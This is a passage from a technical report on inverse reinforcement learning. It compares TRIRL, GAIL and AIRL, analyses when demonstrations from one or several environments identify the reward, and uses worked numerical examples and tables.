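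The penalty divides the change in the learner's log-odds by 1 + η = 10, so they rise from 0 to only 0.62, and the learner goes left 65 per cent of the time. The corrected step size is 0.5/10 = 0.05. The corrected reward is 0.21 for left and −0.41 for right. The difference is 0.62, which equals the learner's log-odds, so the learner is exactly soft-optimal for the corrected reward.

| Round | Learner goes left | Corrected reward, left minus right |
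|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 2 | 72% | 0.94 |
| 3 | 75% | 1.09 |
| Limit | 78% | 1.25 |

The limit is the β = 9 equilibrium from the earlier discussion of entropy, slightly short of the expert.

Diwan and colleagues also claim that the divergence from the expert falls in every round. Their proof shows only that the reward moves in a direction that improves the dual, so it guarantees this only for sufficiently small steps. With η = 1 in this example, the corrected step size is 0.25, and the learner goes left 96 per cent of the time after one round and 17 per cent after two. Each policy is still exactly soft-optimal for its own reward, but the second is further from the expert than the random policy was.

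In a grid world, Diwan and colleagues computed exact density ratios and found each policy by soft value iteration, which solves the soft value equations by repeated substitution. The divergence from the expert fell steadily over about 200 rounds. They report that TRIRL recovered the expert's policy exactly, and the expert's reward except for the ambiguity that shaping creates. With a finite β, though, the policy match can be very close but not exact.

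### Why a very good classifier helps TRIRL and hurts GAIL

On the simulated Ant, Diwan and colleagues varied the number of discriminator steps per policy step from 0.1 to 20. TRIRL's return stayed high throughout, even with a near-perfect discriminator, but GAIL was very sensitive to the ratio.

When the classifier separates expert from learner almost perfectly, GAIL's reward changes sharply at the boundary and hardly at all elsewhere. Ho and Ermon's reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the classifier's probability that a step came from the expert. For two steps with log density ratios of −10 and −20, the rewards are about 0.00005 and 0.000000002, so the learner gets almost no signal that the first is more like the expert's behaviour.

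TRIRL uses the log-odds of the same classifier, which stay at −10 and −20, and mixes only a small fraction of them into the stored reward. A more accurate ratio therefore gives a better direction for the reward without forcing a large policy change.

The benefit depends on an accurate ratio. A classifier flexible enough to separate every sample it has seen can still get the ratio wrong, because more training can keep raising its log-odds far beyond the true log ratio. TRIRL's step size limits the damage from such errors but does not remove them.

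### Where the deployed version departs from the theorem

On robots, Diwan and colleagues train the policy with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that only approximates the best policy within the trust region, so the policy and reward no longer match exactly. The calculation behind the correction also shows that if the next policy step is exact, it multiplies the mismatch by η/(1 + η). With η = 99, only 1 per cent of the mismatch disappears in each round, so small errors can build up.

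The best-performing version enforces the trust region separately in every state, so each state has its own η, and the correction uses the largest one. In states with a smaller η, the policy has moved further than the corrected reward implies, so it is no longer exactly soft-optimal. A simpler version with a single penalty follows the theorem more closely but imitates less well. Its aggregate score was 0.63, compared with 0.79 for the best version and 0.33 for GAIL, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the expert.

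The corrected reward is also a weighted sum of every classifier trained so far. Storing all of them would take too much memory, so the method keeps about the last 100 and fits a neural network to the older part of the sum. Diwan and colleagues use such a network when they train new agents, which adds its own error to the reward.

The correction still seems to matter in practice. Versions without it performed poorly, as did GAIL with the same trust-region policy updates, so those updates alone do not explain the improvement.

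### How the three methods compare

| Method | Exact in theory | Approximate in practice | Recovery supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-IRL | Convergence to zero likelihood gradient, given exact soft Q-values | Policy lags behind the reward; soft actor-critic replaces exact values | Stationarity, at a global maximum that fits the expert |
| TRRO and PIRO | Likelihood never falls, given exact policies, but the stated constant stops all progress | Adjustable penalty; a few rounds of soft actor-critic | Stationarity, if PIRO reaches the same maximum; no theorem says that it does |
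| TRIRL | New policy is soft-optimal for the corrected reward | Density ratios, policy steps and stored reward | Stationarity, as β grows and training converges |

TRIRL has the strongest result for a reward saved partway through training. If its policy steps are exact, a new agent trained on the saved reward with the same entropy weight will reach the policy the learner had when the reward was saved, even if that policy is still far from the expert's. In ML-IRL, an agent trained this way may reach a somewhat different policy, because the learner's policy is not yet optimal for the saved reward.

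None of the three theorems guarantees that the learned reward will transfer or equal the true reward. All three methods can restrict the reward to a function of the state alone, but whether that is enough depends on the environment, as it does for f-IRL.

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the loop between reward and policy altogether. The method fits a generative model to the expert's actions, uses it to determine how the soft Q-value changes with the action, estimates the values and then calculates the reward. Because no learner is involved, the reward cannot be relative to a learner's policy. But comparing actions within a state leaves an unknown offset for each state, which the method must infer in a separate stage. These offsets are the arbitrary function f(s) described earlier, which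 demonstrations from one environment cannot determine without further assumptions.

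## When demonstrations from one environment identify the reward

Those unknown offsets remain even if training has converged and an analyst knows the expert's policy, the dynamics and the discount factor exactly. Whether the analyst can then recover the true reward depends on the environment and on what they can assume about the reward.

### Any value function gives a reward that fits

The rewards that fit a soft-optimal policy π are log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[ v(s′) | s, a ], where v can be any function of the state. Cao and colleagues prove that, for each choice of v, this is the only reward with π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its soft value.

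Substituting this reward into the soft value equations gives Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s). The action probabilities sum to 1, so the log of the sum of exp Q(s, a) over actions is v(s), and v satisfies the equations. These equations have only one solution, so v must be the soft value.

An analyst who knew how much the expert valued each state could therefore calculate the reward. But the policy contains no information about those values, so with n states, n numbers are missing, just as two were missing in the two-state world. Cao and colleagues trace the problem to the two reasons an expert can have for choosing an action: it may give a high immediate reward, or it may lead to a good state.

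One of the n missing numbers is a constant added to every reward, which doesn't affect which policy is best. Finding the others requires an extra assumption, usually that the reward depends only on the state. There are then only n rewards to find, and with two or more actions the policy provides at least n numbers, though some of them may be redundant.

### AIRL's theorem for state-only rewards

Fu and colleagues say the state-only assumption is enough if the environment is decomposable, meaning that all its states are linked. Two states are linked if some state, which may be one of the two, can reach each of them in a single step. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C.

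Their Theorem 5.1 concerns a true reward that depends only on the state. If a learned state-only reward r′ produces the expert's policy in a decomposable environment, then r′ equals the true reward r plus a constant, and it transfers to any dynamics. The proof has five steps:

1. Two rewards with the same soft-optimal policy have Q-functions that differ only by some function f(s).
2. Substituting this into the soft value equations gives r′(s) = r(s) + γ E[ f(s′) | s, a ] − f(s).
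3. Neither reward depends on the action, so E[ f(s′) | s, a ] must be the same for every action in state s.
4. Therefore every state that can follow s has the same value of f.
5. All states are linked, so f is constant, and r′ − r is constant too.

An environment that alternates between day and night shows why some such condition is necessary. Suppose the agent chooses which room to be in, but every daytime state leads to a night-time state and every night-time state to a daytime one. Adding 1 to every daytime reward and subtracting 2 from every night-time reward changes no choice, because the agent cannot alter the sequence. The expert's behaviour therefore cannot show whether the expert prefers day or night. The condition correctly excludes this environment, because its daytime states are not linked to its night-time states. Adding a "wait" action that keeps the agent in its current state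 would link them.

### The step that fails when outcomes involve chance

The fourth step of the proof is valid if each action leads to a single state with certainty, because the expected value of f is then its value at that state. If an action can have several outcomes, the third step requires only that the averages of f be equal, which is possible even when its values differ.

Cao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which all states are linked, but watching the expert gives no information about the reward. The expert has only one action, which can lead to any state, so it has no choices.

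In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) give a counterexample with three states, here called left, middle and right. From the middle, the agent moves to each of the three states with probability one third. If it reaches either end, it stays there forever. All three states are linked through the middle, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that AIRL cannot recover the reward here.

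These probabilities are averages over the expert's actions, and the conclusion depends on what the separate actions do. Suppose there are three actions in every state:

- If all three have the same effect, the expert chooses at random under any state-only reward. The demonstrations reveal nothing, and the counterexample works.
- If each action in the middle leads to a different state with certainty, the expert's equal choice among them shows that it values the three states equally. The reward must then be the same in all three, so the demonstrations identify it up to a constant.

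A counterexample can also have actions with different effects. Take states A, B and C with a discount factor of 0.5. In every state, "steady" leads to B, and "toss" flips a fair coin that leads to A or C. Because the options are the same everywhere, the soft values of two states differ by exactly as much as their rewards. The expert's log-odds of choosing "steady" are therefore

0.5 × [ r(B) − ½ r(A) − ½ r(C) ]

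The demonstrations show how B compares with the average of A and C, but not how A compares with C. The table gives three rewards that fit the same expert. The last column gives each reward's prediction for a new environment where the agent can go directly to A or C.

| Reward in A, B, C | Chooses "steady" | Chooses A over C in the new environment |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 62% | 50% |
| 2, 2, 0 | 62% | 73% |
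| 0, 2, 2 | 62% | 27% |

All three rewards depend only on the state, and all three states are linked, so Theorem 5.1 is false for stochastic environments. The example does not affect Fu and colleagues' separate theorem about the state-only part of AIRL's discriminator, because that theorem assumes deterministic dynamics.

### The condition that does the work

The correct condition follows from the third step of the proof. In each state, subtracting the next-state probabilities of one baseline action from those of each other action gives a row with one entry per state. The expected value of f is the same for every action exactly when the dot product of each row with f is zero.

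A constant f always satisfies these equations, because the entries in each row add up to zero. It is the only solution if the rows have rank n − 1, where the rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a combination of the others. If the rank is lower, some non-constant f also satisfies the equations, which gives a second state-only reward with the same soft-optimal policy. Cao and colleagues prove that an equivalent condition is necessary and sufficient. They also show that the second reward always differs from the first by more than a constant.

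The rank condition fails if, with "steady" as the baseline, "toss" gives the row (½, −1, ½) in every state. The rank is then 1, but three states require 2. The function f with values 0 in A, 1 in B and 2 in C has an expected value of 1 under both actions, so the expert's choices cannot reveal it.

The example passes the rank test if we add a third action, a loaded coin that leads to A with probability ¼ and to C with probability ¾. Its row is (¼, −1, ¾), which is not a multiple of the first row, so the rank is 2. The three rewards in the table now produce different behaviour. Under the first, the expert tosses the two coins equally often. Under the second, it chooses the fair coin 29 per cent of the time and the loaded coin 23 per cent. Under the third, the figures are 25 and 33 per cent.

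Cao and colleagues also show when Fu and colleagues' simpler condition is enough. Linked states are necessary and sufficient if the environment is deterministic, or if each state has as many independent actions as possible next states. Actions are independent if no action's next-state probabilities are a linear combination of the others'. With three possible next states, three independent actions are needed; "steady" and the fair coin provide two, and the loaded coin provides the third.

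This explains why AIRL can succeed in random environments that its proof does not cover. Fu and colleagues tested it on environments with 16 states, 4 actions and random transition probabilities, and the state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant. Such an environment gives 48 rows, and the condition requires a rank of only 15, which random rows almost always have.

The same equations provide a partial test of the state-only assumption. Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward can explain the policy if and only if the differences between the log-probabilities of actions all come from one value function. In the two-state world from the first section, this condition requires the expert to choose B equally often from A and from B. If switching reduced the reward, the expert would tend to stay where it was, and no state-only reward would fit.

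### Averaging over actions loses the constraints

Zhang, Liu and colleagues propose a different replacement for decomposability. Let P be the matrix of next-state probabilities under the expert's policy, averaged over actions, and let I be the identity matrix. They require P − I to have rank n − 1.

They start from the equation in the second step of AIRL's proof, write b for the difference r′ − r, and average over the expert's actions to get

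b = (γP − I) f

They then argue that if the rank condition holds and γ approaches 1, f must be constant. But they solve the equation with b set to zero, which assumes that the two rewards are already equal. For any γ below 1, the matrix γP − I is invertible, so every possible b has a matching f, and the averaged equation rules out no rewards. The requirement that each action separately give the same result does rule out rewards, but averaging removes it.

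The examples above show that the proposed condition is neither sufficient nor necessary. With "steady" and the fair coin, every row of P is about (0.19, 0.62, 0.19), so P − I has rank 2 and meets the condition, although at least three different rewards fit. In the left–middle–right environment, P − I has rank 1 and doesn't meet the condition, but the demonstrations identify the reward if each action has its own destination.

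| Environment | All states linked | Rank of P − I is 2 | Rank of action differences is 2 | Demonstrations identify the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Steady" and fair coin | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "Steady", fair coin and loaded coin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Left–middle–right, identical actions | Yes | No | No | No |
| Left–middle–right, one action per destination | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat the averaging argument and call the condition necessary and sufficient. They then use random matrix theory to show that P − I almost always has rank n − 1 in large environments with random transition probabilities. But P − I is the wrong matrix for deciding whether demonstrations identify the reward, because the result would still hold if every action in a state had the same effect, and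 then the demonstrations would reveal nothing about a state-only reward.

### What a deadline adds

When the expert has a fixed number of steps, demonstrations from one environment can identify even a reward that depends on the action. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) study this case in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with a reward that stays the same over time. The expert's policy changes as the last step approaches, and these changes give information about the reward.

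In the two-state world, for example, only the immediate reward matters on the last step. An expert with the true reward, which depends only on the current state, then chooses at random. An expert with the shaped reward from the first section, which gives a reward of 1 for switching from A to B, would switch from A 73 per cent of the time. Without a deadline, the two rewards gave identical behaviour. The last step shows how the actions within each state compare, and the step before it shows how the two states compare.

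Kim and colleagues distinguish weak from strong identifiability. Weak identifiability means that the policy determines every trajectory's return up to a constant. This holds in a deterministic environment with one starting state, because of the trajectory formula described earlier. Strong identifiability means that the policy determines the reward of each state-action pair up to a constant, which requires enough different trajectories to work out the individual rewards from the returns.

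They describe the necessary variety with a graph that has a node for each state-action pair and an arrow for each possible transition. The graph is coverable if there is some number of steps after which the agent could be at any node. Cao and colleagues give a related sufficient condition for deterministic environments, which is that the agent can stay in the starting state and can reach every other state within d steps. Demonstrations with any deadline of at least d + 1 steps then identify the reward. In the two-state world, d is 1, so a deadline of two steps is enough.

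The day-and-night environment fails this test too, because after any fixed number of steps, the states the agent could be in are either all daytime or all night-time. Random transitions can also prevent identification. In an example from Kim and colleagues, every action leads to a state chosen uniformly at random. One state is worth 10 more than the rest, but the expert still acts at random because no action makes reaching that state more likely.

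To identify the reward using a deadline, the analyst must know when the deadline falls, observe how the policy changes before it, and know any reward given at the end. The reward must also stay the same over time. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the formula for rewards that can change at every step, and that formula still contains an arbitrary value for each state at each time step.

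### A unique answer can still be wrong

The rank condition guarantees that only one state-only reward fits, up to a constant, but the expert's reward may still depend on more than the state.

Suppose an expert in the three-action environment does not care whether it is in A, B or C, but tossing either coin costs it 0.5. It chooses "steady" 45 per cent of the time and each coin 27 per cent. An expert with no tossing cost and a reward of 1 in B behaves identically. An analyst who assumes that the reward depends only on the state will therefore find a unique reward that fits the behaviour perfectly, and wrongly conclude that the first expert prefers B. In a new environment where the agent can go to any of the three states at no cost, the recovered reward predicts that the expert will choose B 45 per cent of the time, but it would actually do so 33 per cent of the time.

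Allowing the reward to depend on the action avoids this error but brings back the n missing numbers. Without a deadline, no single environment can then identify the reward, whatever its dynamics, because Cao and colleagues' formula gives a reward that fits the demonstrations for every value function. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that if a reward is stored by state and action, the analyst has to recover it up to a constant for it to transfer to new environments, and recovering it only up to potential shaping is not enough.

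According to Fu and colleagues' Theorem 5.2, when the true reward depends only on the state, any reward that transfers to every possible dynamics must also depend only on the state. This is correct for rewards stored by state and action. A short proof uses dynamics in which actions have no effect on the next state. The expert then chooses at random, so a reward that favoured one action would produce a different policy.

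The theorem also covers rewards that depend on the next state, but it is false for them. The shaped reward in the first section, when written as a function of the state and next state, gives the right policy under any dynamics. The published proof gives only one example of a reward that fails to transfer, and that reward depends on the action.

### A wrong model of the expert's randomness

All these results assume that the expert is soft-optimal, so that log-probabilities measure how much better one action is than another. Some departures from this assumption are harmless. If the expert's entropy weight is 2 and the analyst assumes 1, the recovered state-only reward is half the true one, plus a constant. A new agent trained on this reward with an entropy weight of 1 will behave as the expert would, even after the dynamics change.

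Other errors change which states the expert seems to prefer. Economists derive the soft-optimal formula by assuming that the expert's choices look random because of hidden bonuses and penalties that vary from moment to moment. Rawat and Rust explain that the formula requires these shocks to be independent across actions and to follow the type 1 extreme value distribution.

Suppose the expert in the three-action environment is indifferent between states, but its shocks for the two coins are always the same because they reflect its mood for gambling. It chooses "steady" half the time and each coin a quarter of the time. Under the soft-optimal formula, this two-to-one ratio implies an advantage of log 2 = 0.69 for "steady", so B appears to be worth 1.39 more than A or C. The rank condition holds and the fit is perfect, so neither check reveals the error.

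Zhang, Liu and colleagues study another mismatch, in which the expert maximises return without an entropy term but the learner inside AIRL uses soft actor-critic, which adds one. They derive a recovered reward with an extra term, the expected log-probability of the expert's next action multiplied by γ and the entropy weight. This term depends on the expert's policy and therefore on the original dynamics. They conclude that soft actor-critic cannot recover a transferable reward, and recommend learning the reward with proximal policy optimization instead.

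The extra term comes from giving the expert and the learner different objectives, not from soft actor-critic itself. AIRL's proof, in the appendix to Fu and colleagues' paper, uses the soft value equations, which include entropy, for both rewards, so the entropy terms cancel. This contradicts Zhang, Liu and colleagues, who say the proof uses the ordinary value equations, without entropy.

The result's own assumptions also undermine it. An expert without an entropy term that has one best action in each state takes that action with probability 1, and the log of 1 is zero, so the extra term disappears. The first step of AIRL's proof also fails for such an expert, because doubling the reward leaves the best actions unchanged but doubles the differences between the actions' Q-values.

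Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, later gave a different explanation for poor transfer with soft actor-critic. They attributed it to noisy updates caused by training on data from older policies.

Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning* analyses errors in the assumed model more generally, together with the ambiguity that remains when the model is right.

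### Nearly unidentifiable rewards need a great deal of data

With finite data, an environment that barely satisfies the rank condition can still give a poor estimate of the reward. Cao and colleagues note that small errors in the estimated policy become large errors in the reward when the equations for the value function are close to losing rank.

In the three-action environment, the expert's log-odds of choosing the loaded coin over the fair one are 0.125 × [ r(C) − r(A) ], so any error in the estimated log-odds is multiplied by eight in the estimated reward difference. If the loaded coin led to C 51 per cent of the time instead of 75, the error would be multiplied by 200. The table shows how many choices an analyst would need to observe to get a standard error of 0.1 when the true reward is 1 in B and 0 elsewhere.

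| Quantity | Loaded coin leads to C | Observed choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| B compared with the average of A and C | 75% | about 2,300 |
| C compared with A | 75% | about 47,000 |
| C compared with A | 51% | about 29 million |

The rank is 2 in every row, so unlimited data would identify the reward in both versions of the environment. But with 50,000 demonstrated choices, an analyst could compare C with A fairly well in one version and hardly at all in the other.

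Large environments can make this worse. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou argue that reward recovery stays robust as the number of states grows, because all but one of the singular values of P − I are close to 1. A singular value close to zero would mean that some change in f barely affects the equations. But the singular values of P − I stay near 1 because the identity matrix is subtracted, and the matrix of action differences has no such term. With their random transition probabilities, 900 states and two actions, none of the singular values of the action-difference matrix would be much above 0.09, and this limit shrinks as the number of states grows. Each action in such an environment leads almost anywhere, so the expert's choices have little effect on where it goes and reveal little about which states it prefers.

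## What several environments, or a demonstrator who is still learning, add

When the reward may depend on the action, demonstrations in a single environment leave one number per state unknown. Observing an expert with the same reward in a second environment can determine those numbers without any assumption about the reward's form.

### Reward changes hidden in both environments

The changes to a reward that leave the soft-optimal policy unchanged are the terms f(s) − γ E[ f(s′) | s, a ] described earlier, so they depend on the environment's dynamics and discount factor. If two experts share a reward but act in environments that differ in dynamics, discount factor or both, their policies cannot rule out changes that leave the soft-optimal policy the same in both environments. Adding a constant is always one of these changes. Cao and colleagues prove that if there are no others, the two policies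 determine the reward up to a constant.

In the two-state world, state B has a reward of 1 and state A has a reward of 0. The rewired version swaps the effects of "stay" and "switch". The table shows the chance that an agent trained to convergence on each reward heads for B.

| Reward | Original, γ = 0.5 | Rewired, γ = 0.5 | Original, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 62% | 62% | 71% |
| Shaped reward, stored by state and action | 62% | 18% | 52% |
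| Log of the expert's policy | 62% | 38% | 62% |

A second expert from either of the last two columns is enough to reject both false rewards. The more patient expert helps because shaping terms built for γ = 0.5 no longer cancel when γ = 0.9.

A little algebra rejects every other false reward too. Let x be V(B) − V(A) in the original environment, and y the same difference in the rewired one. The rewards implied by the two policies have to agree:

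- For "switch" minus "stay" in state A, the original policy implies 0.5 − 0.5x and the rewired policy implies −0.5 + 0.5y, so x + y = 2.
- For "stay" in B minus "stay" in A, they imply 0.5 + 0.5x and −0.5 + 1.5y, so 3y − x = 2.

The only solution is x = y = 1. Substituting it back gives the true reward, which is 1 higher in B than in A for both actions.

### A rank test for pairs of environments

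Cao and colleagues' condition is awkward to check in practice. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with an equivalent test on a matrix. The matrix has a row for each state-action pair and a column for each state in each environment. Each column gives the effect on the implied rewards of raising one state's value by 1. For the original and rewired environments it is:

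| | Original, A | Original, B | Rewired, A | Rewired, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Switch in A | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Switch in B | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

With n states, the two experts identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. Here the first two columns add up to 0.5 in every row, and so do the last two. This is the only linear dependence among the columns, and it corresponds to the added constant, so the rank is 3, which meets the condition. If both experts acted in the original environment, the last two columns would repeat the first two and the rank would be 2.

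When only the discount factor differs, the test reduces to the rank condition on action differences from the previous section. The world with "steady" and a fair coin therefore fails this test too. Its three candidate rewards predict the same behaviour at every discount factor, because no choice in that world separates A from C.

Rolland and colleagues ran the test on a grid of 100 squares where noise sometimes sends a move to the wrong square. A pair of experts facing different amounts of noise passed, and so did a pair with the same noise but different discount factors. In both cases, the recovered reward matched the true one up to a constant.

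When the dynamics are estimated, a tiny error can raise the rank of a matrix that should fail the test. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the matrix's second-smallest singular value to exceed ε √(2|A|) times the larger discount factor, where |A| is the number of actions and ε bounds the error in each action's transition matrix. With four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.025.

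Passing the test does not guarantee that the experts share a reward. Suppose the expert in the original environment values B at 1, but a different expert in the rewired environment values B at 2 and goes there 73 per cent of the time. Exactly one reward, up to a constant, fits both experts perfectly: 0 for staying in A, −0.25 for leaving it, 1.25 for staying in B and 1.5 for leaving it. This reward depends on the action as well as the state, although both experts care only about the state.

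### Variables that nobody controls

In some environments, no number of experts is enough to recover the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove this whenever the state includes an exogenous variable, meaning one that evolves independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. For a farmer, the weather is such a variable. Adding 5 to the reward on every sunny day changes none of the farmer's decisions, in any climate and at any discount factor, so observing farmers in a hundred different climates would not reveal whether they like sunshine.

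Observing farmers in several climates could still reveal enough to predict their decisions in a new climate, even if it doesn't identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues tested a grid where wind pushes the agent around. Observing four experts under different wind patterns did not identify the reward, but it was enough to train an optimal agent for other wind patterns. The unidentified part of the reward would matter if a new environment let the agent control the wind.

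Restricting the reward's form can also help. Rolland and colleagues modeled a firm's investment decisions with 400 states and an exogenous productivity shock. Data from two experts gave a matrix of rank 552, below the 799 needed for identification. Once they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), data from the same two experts were enough to determine all three weights exactly.

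### Transfer to particular environments

These cases suggest aiming for a reward that works in the environments where someone will use it, which is a weaker goal than identifying the true reward. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward that fits two experts yields the right policy in a third environment if and only if each change to the reward that leaves both experts' policies the same also leaves the right policy in the third environment the same.

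With finite data, a yes-or-no condition is too coarse. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) uses principal angles, which measure how far apart two sets of directions lie. Ignoring constant shifts in the reward, each version of the two-state world has one direction of reward change that does not affect behaviour, so one angle describes each pair of versions. For a reward error halfway between the two directions, the last column gives the share of its length that affects behaviour in either environment.

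| Second environment, paired with the original at γ = 0.5 | Angle | Visible share of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Rewired, γ = 0.5 | 53° | 45% |
| Original, γ = 0.9 | 15° | 13% |
| Original, γ = 0.6 | 4° | 4% |

All three pairs pass the rank test, but the last would need far more demonstrations to expose the same error.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward learned from two experts transfers to any dynamics if the experts' own dynamics differ enough. With one expert, they guarantee transfer only to small changes in the dynamics. The shaped reward in the second row of the first table fits this pattern. If each action has the opposite effect 5 per cent of the time, an agent trained on the shaped reward picks the action meant to reach B 63 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the true reward. The shaped reward fails badly only when the effects swap completely.

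### Learning the reward and the new policy together

Often the demonstrations come from one source environment, such as a test track, and the policy is meant for one known target environment, such as city streets. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies how errors in the reward affect the policy for the target. The data contain expert transitions from the source and ordinary transitions, without rewards, from the target.

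An anchor removes the ambiguity by assuming the average reward in each state under some chosen policy, for example by setting the reward for giving a patient no treatment to a known value. This supplies the missing number for every state, but how well the reward transfers depends on how accurate the anchor is. Anchoring "stay" at 0 in both states of the two-state world produces the shaped reward under which the agent goes to B 18 per cent of the time after the rewiring.

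Given a correct anchor, the obvious method is to estimate the source reward first and then solve the target problem with that reward fixed. But the fitted source values never satisfy their equations exactly, and the remaining error carries directly into the target values. Hao and colleagues instead solve both sets of equations as one minimax problem, choosing test functions to expose violations of the equations and value estimates to reduce them. To first order, the remaining source error then has no effect on the target values, though errors from estimating the two sets of dynamics remain.

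The bound on the squared error of the target Q-values has one term that falls like 1/√n₁ and another that falls like 1/√n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of source and target transitions. The frozen-reward method has a bound of the same form with different constants. The policy's shortfall depends on the square root of this bound, so halving the guaranteed shortfall takes 16 times as much data from both environments. The theorem also assumes that:

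- the expert is soft-optimal and its policy is known;
- the true functions belong to finite sets of candidates;
- the source data cover the state-action pairs that the best target policy visits.

In a sepsis treatment simulator, with 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes, the joint method cut the mean squared error of the target state values from 83 to 7. The policy's shortfall barely changed, from 0.171 to 0.168. A variant that started from the frozen-reward solution reached the same shortfall even though its reward error was more than three times that of the frozen-reward method, so success in this target is weak evidence that the reward is correct.

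### Choosing where to watch the expert

An observer who can alter the environment can choose which environments to use instead of relying on whatever pair is available. Amin and Singh (2016) introduced this idea in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They consider a reward that depends only on the state and an expert who always takes a best action, with no entropy term. Such an expert shows which option it prefers but not by how much, so each environment provides only inequalities.

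If the observer can impose any dynamics at all, the method has two stages:

1. Pair up the states and let the expert either stay in its current state or move to its partner. Repeating this with the winners finds the best state, and repeating it with the losers finds the worst.
2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying there for ever and a lottery that leads permanently to the best or the worst state. Adjust the odds until the expert is indifferent.

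The odds at which the expert is indifferent show where each state's reward falls between the worst and the best. One environment can test all the states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of states to the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 21 environments are enough. If the observer must choose from a fixed list of environments, Amin and Singh show that picking the one that should rule out the most rewards is close to the best strategy.

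Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the first bounds on how many demonstrations such a strategy needs to learn a transferable reward. They assume a soft-optimal expert with a known entropy weight, a reward that is linear in known features, and a finite list of environments. Their method first cycles through the list to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly requests demonstrations in the environment where they would be most informative. It measures this by how strongly the optimal policy in each environment responds to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

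After n rounds of m demonstrations, the worst shortfall across the listed environments shrinks in proportion to 1/(nm), up to logarithmic factors, because a small reward error causes a shortfall proportional only to the square of the error. The rate depends on how many independent reward directions the environments can reveal, not on how many environments there are, although a longer list lengthens the first phase. The guarantee requires the first phase to take at most half the rounds, and it stops improving with m once m is large. For an environment outside the list, the bound has an extra term for reward directions that no listed environment reveals, and more demonstrations do not reduce that term.

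Villin and colleagues tested the method on random worlds with 20 states and ten very unequal training environments. After 100 demonstrations, they trained agents in 1,000 new environments and recorded the worst shortfall, multiplied here by 100.

| Method | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|
| Active choice, no first phase | 12.6 |
| Active choice after a first phase | 13.6 |
| Cycling through all ten environments | 19.6 |
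| Copying the expert from one environment | 20.0 |
| Policy-independent objective, one environment | 24.4 |
| GAIL, one environment | 96.1 |

The theorem requires the first phase, but the best result came from skipping it, so this requirement is stricter than necessary here. The last two rows distinguish the two kinds of failure described at the start of the report. Both methods used a single environment, so they faced the same ambiguity, but GAIL's reward did about four times worse.

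In a second test, with 100 mazes, the active method without a first phase needed 20 demonstrations to match cycling with 100 demonstrations. This method often chose mazes in which no goal could be reached. In such a maze, an expert who wanders at random shows that all the squares it can reach are equally good.

### A demonstrator who is still learning

A demonstrator's policy can also change while the environment stays the same, because the demonstrator is still learning. Treating its early behaviour as expert behaviour gives a wrong reward, but the way it improves provides information about the true one. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) assumes that each change is a soft policy improvement. ML-IRL's learner takes the same kind of step, but uses a fitted reward, whereas the demonstrator uses the true reward.

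Inverting this step gives a reward from two consecutive policies, π₁ and π₂, where α is the entropy weight:

r̄(s, a) = α log π₂(a | s) + αγ E[ KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) in state s′ ]

The first term treats the new policy as if it were soft-optimal. The second corrects for the demonstrator having judged its actions by what π₁, its policy before the improvement, would do next. The KL divergence measures how much the policy changed in the next state.

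For example, suppose an agent in a hall picks the left or the right room and then one of two doors, after which the episode ends. The doors in the left room are worth 4 and 0, and those in the right room are worth 2 each. The discount factor is 0.5 and the entropy weight is 1. A beginner who picks doors at random expects 2 from either room. After one improvement, it picks the better door in the left room 98 per cent of the time but still chooses between the rooms evenly. An observer who took this for expert behaviour would wrongly conclude that the rooms are equally attractive. The formula corrects this by adding 0.66 to the reward for going left, because the policy changed only in the left room, where the KL divergence between the old and new policies is 1.33. An agent trained on the corrected reward goes left 66 per cent of the time, as a soft-optimal agent would under the true reward.

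Jacq and colleagues found the same in a grid world. After one improvement from random behaviour, the demonstrator scored 0.72. An agent trained on the reward recovered from the demonstrator's two policies scored 5.68, the best possible. When the observer had to estimate the policies from 1,000 steps of each, it beat three of four kinds of demonstrator and did slightly worse than the fourth, which used Q-learning.

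The recovered reward still differs from the true one by potential shaping. Watching the learner for longer does not remove this difference, because Jacq and colleagues prove that shaping leaves every soft improvement step unchanged. Under their model, a beginner observed for two steps reveals exactly as much about the reward as a finished expert in the same environment.

### Everything depends on the assumed learning rule

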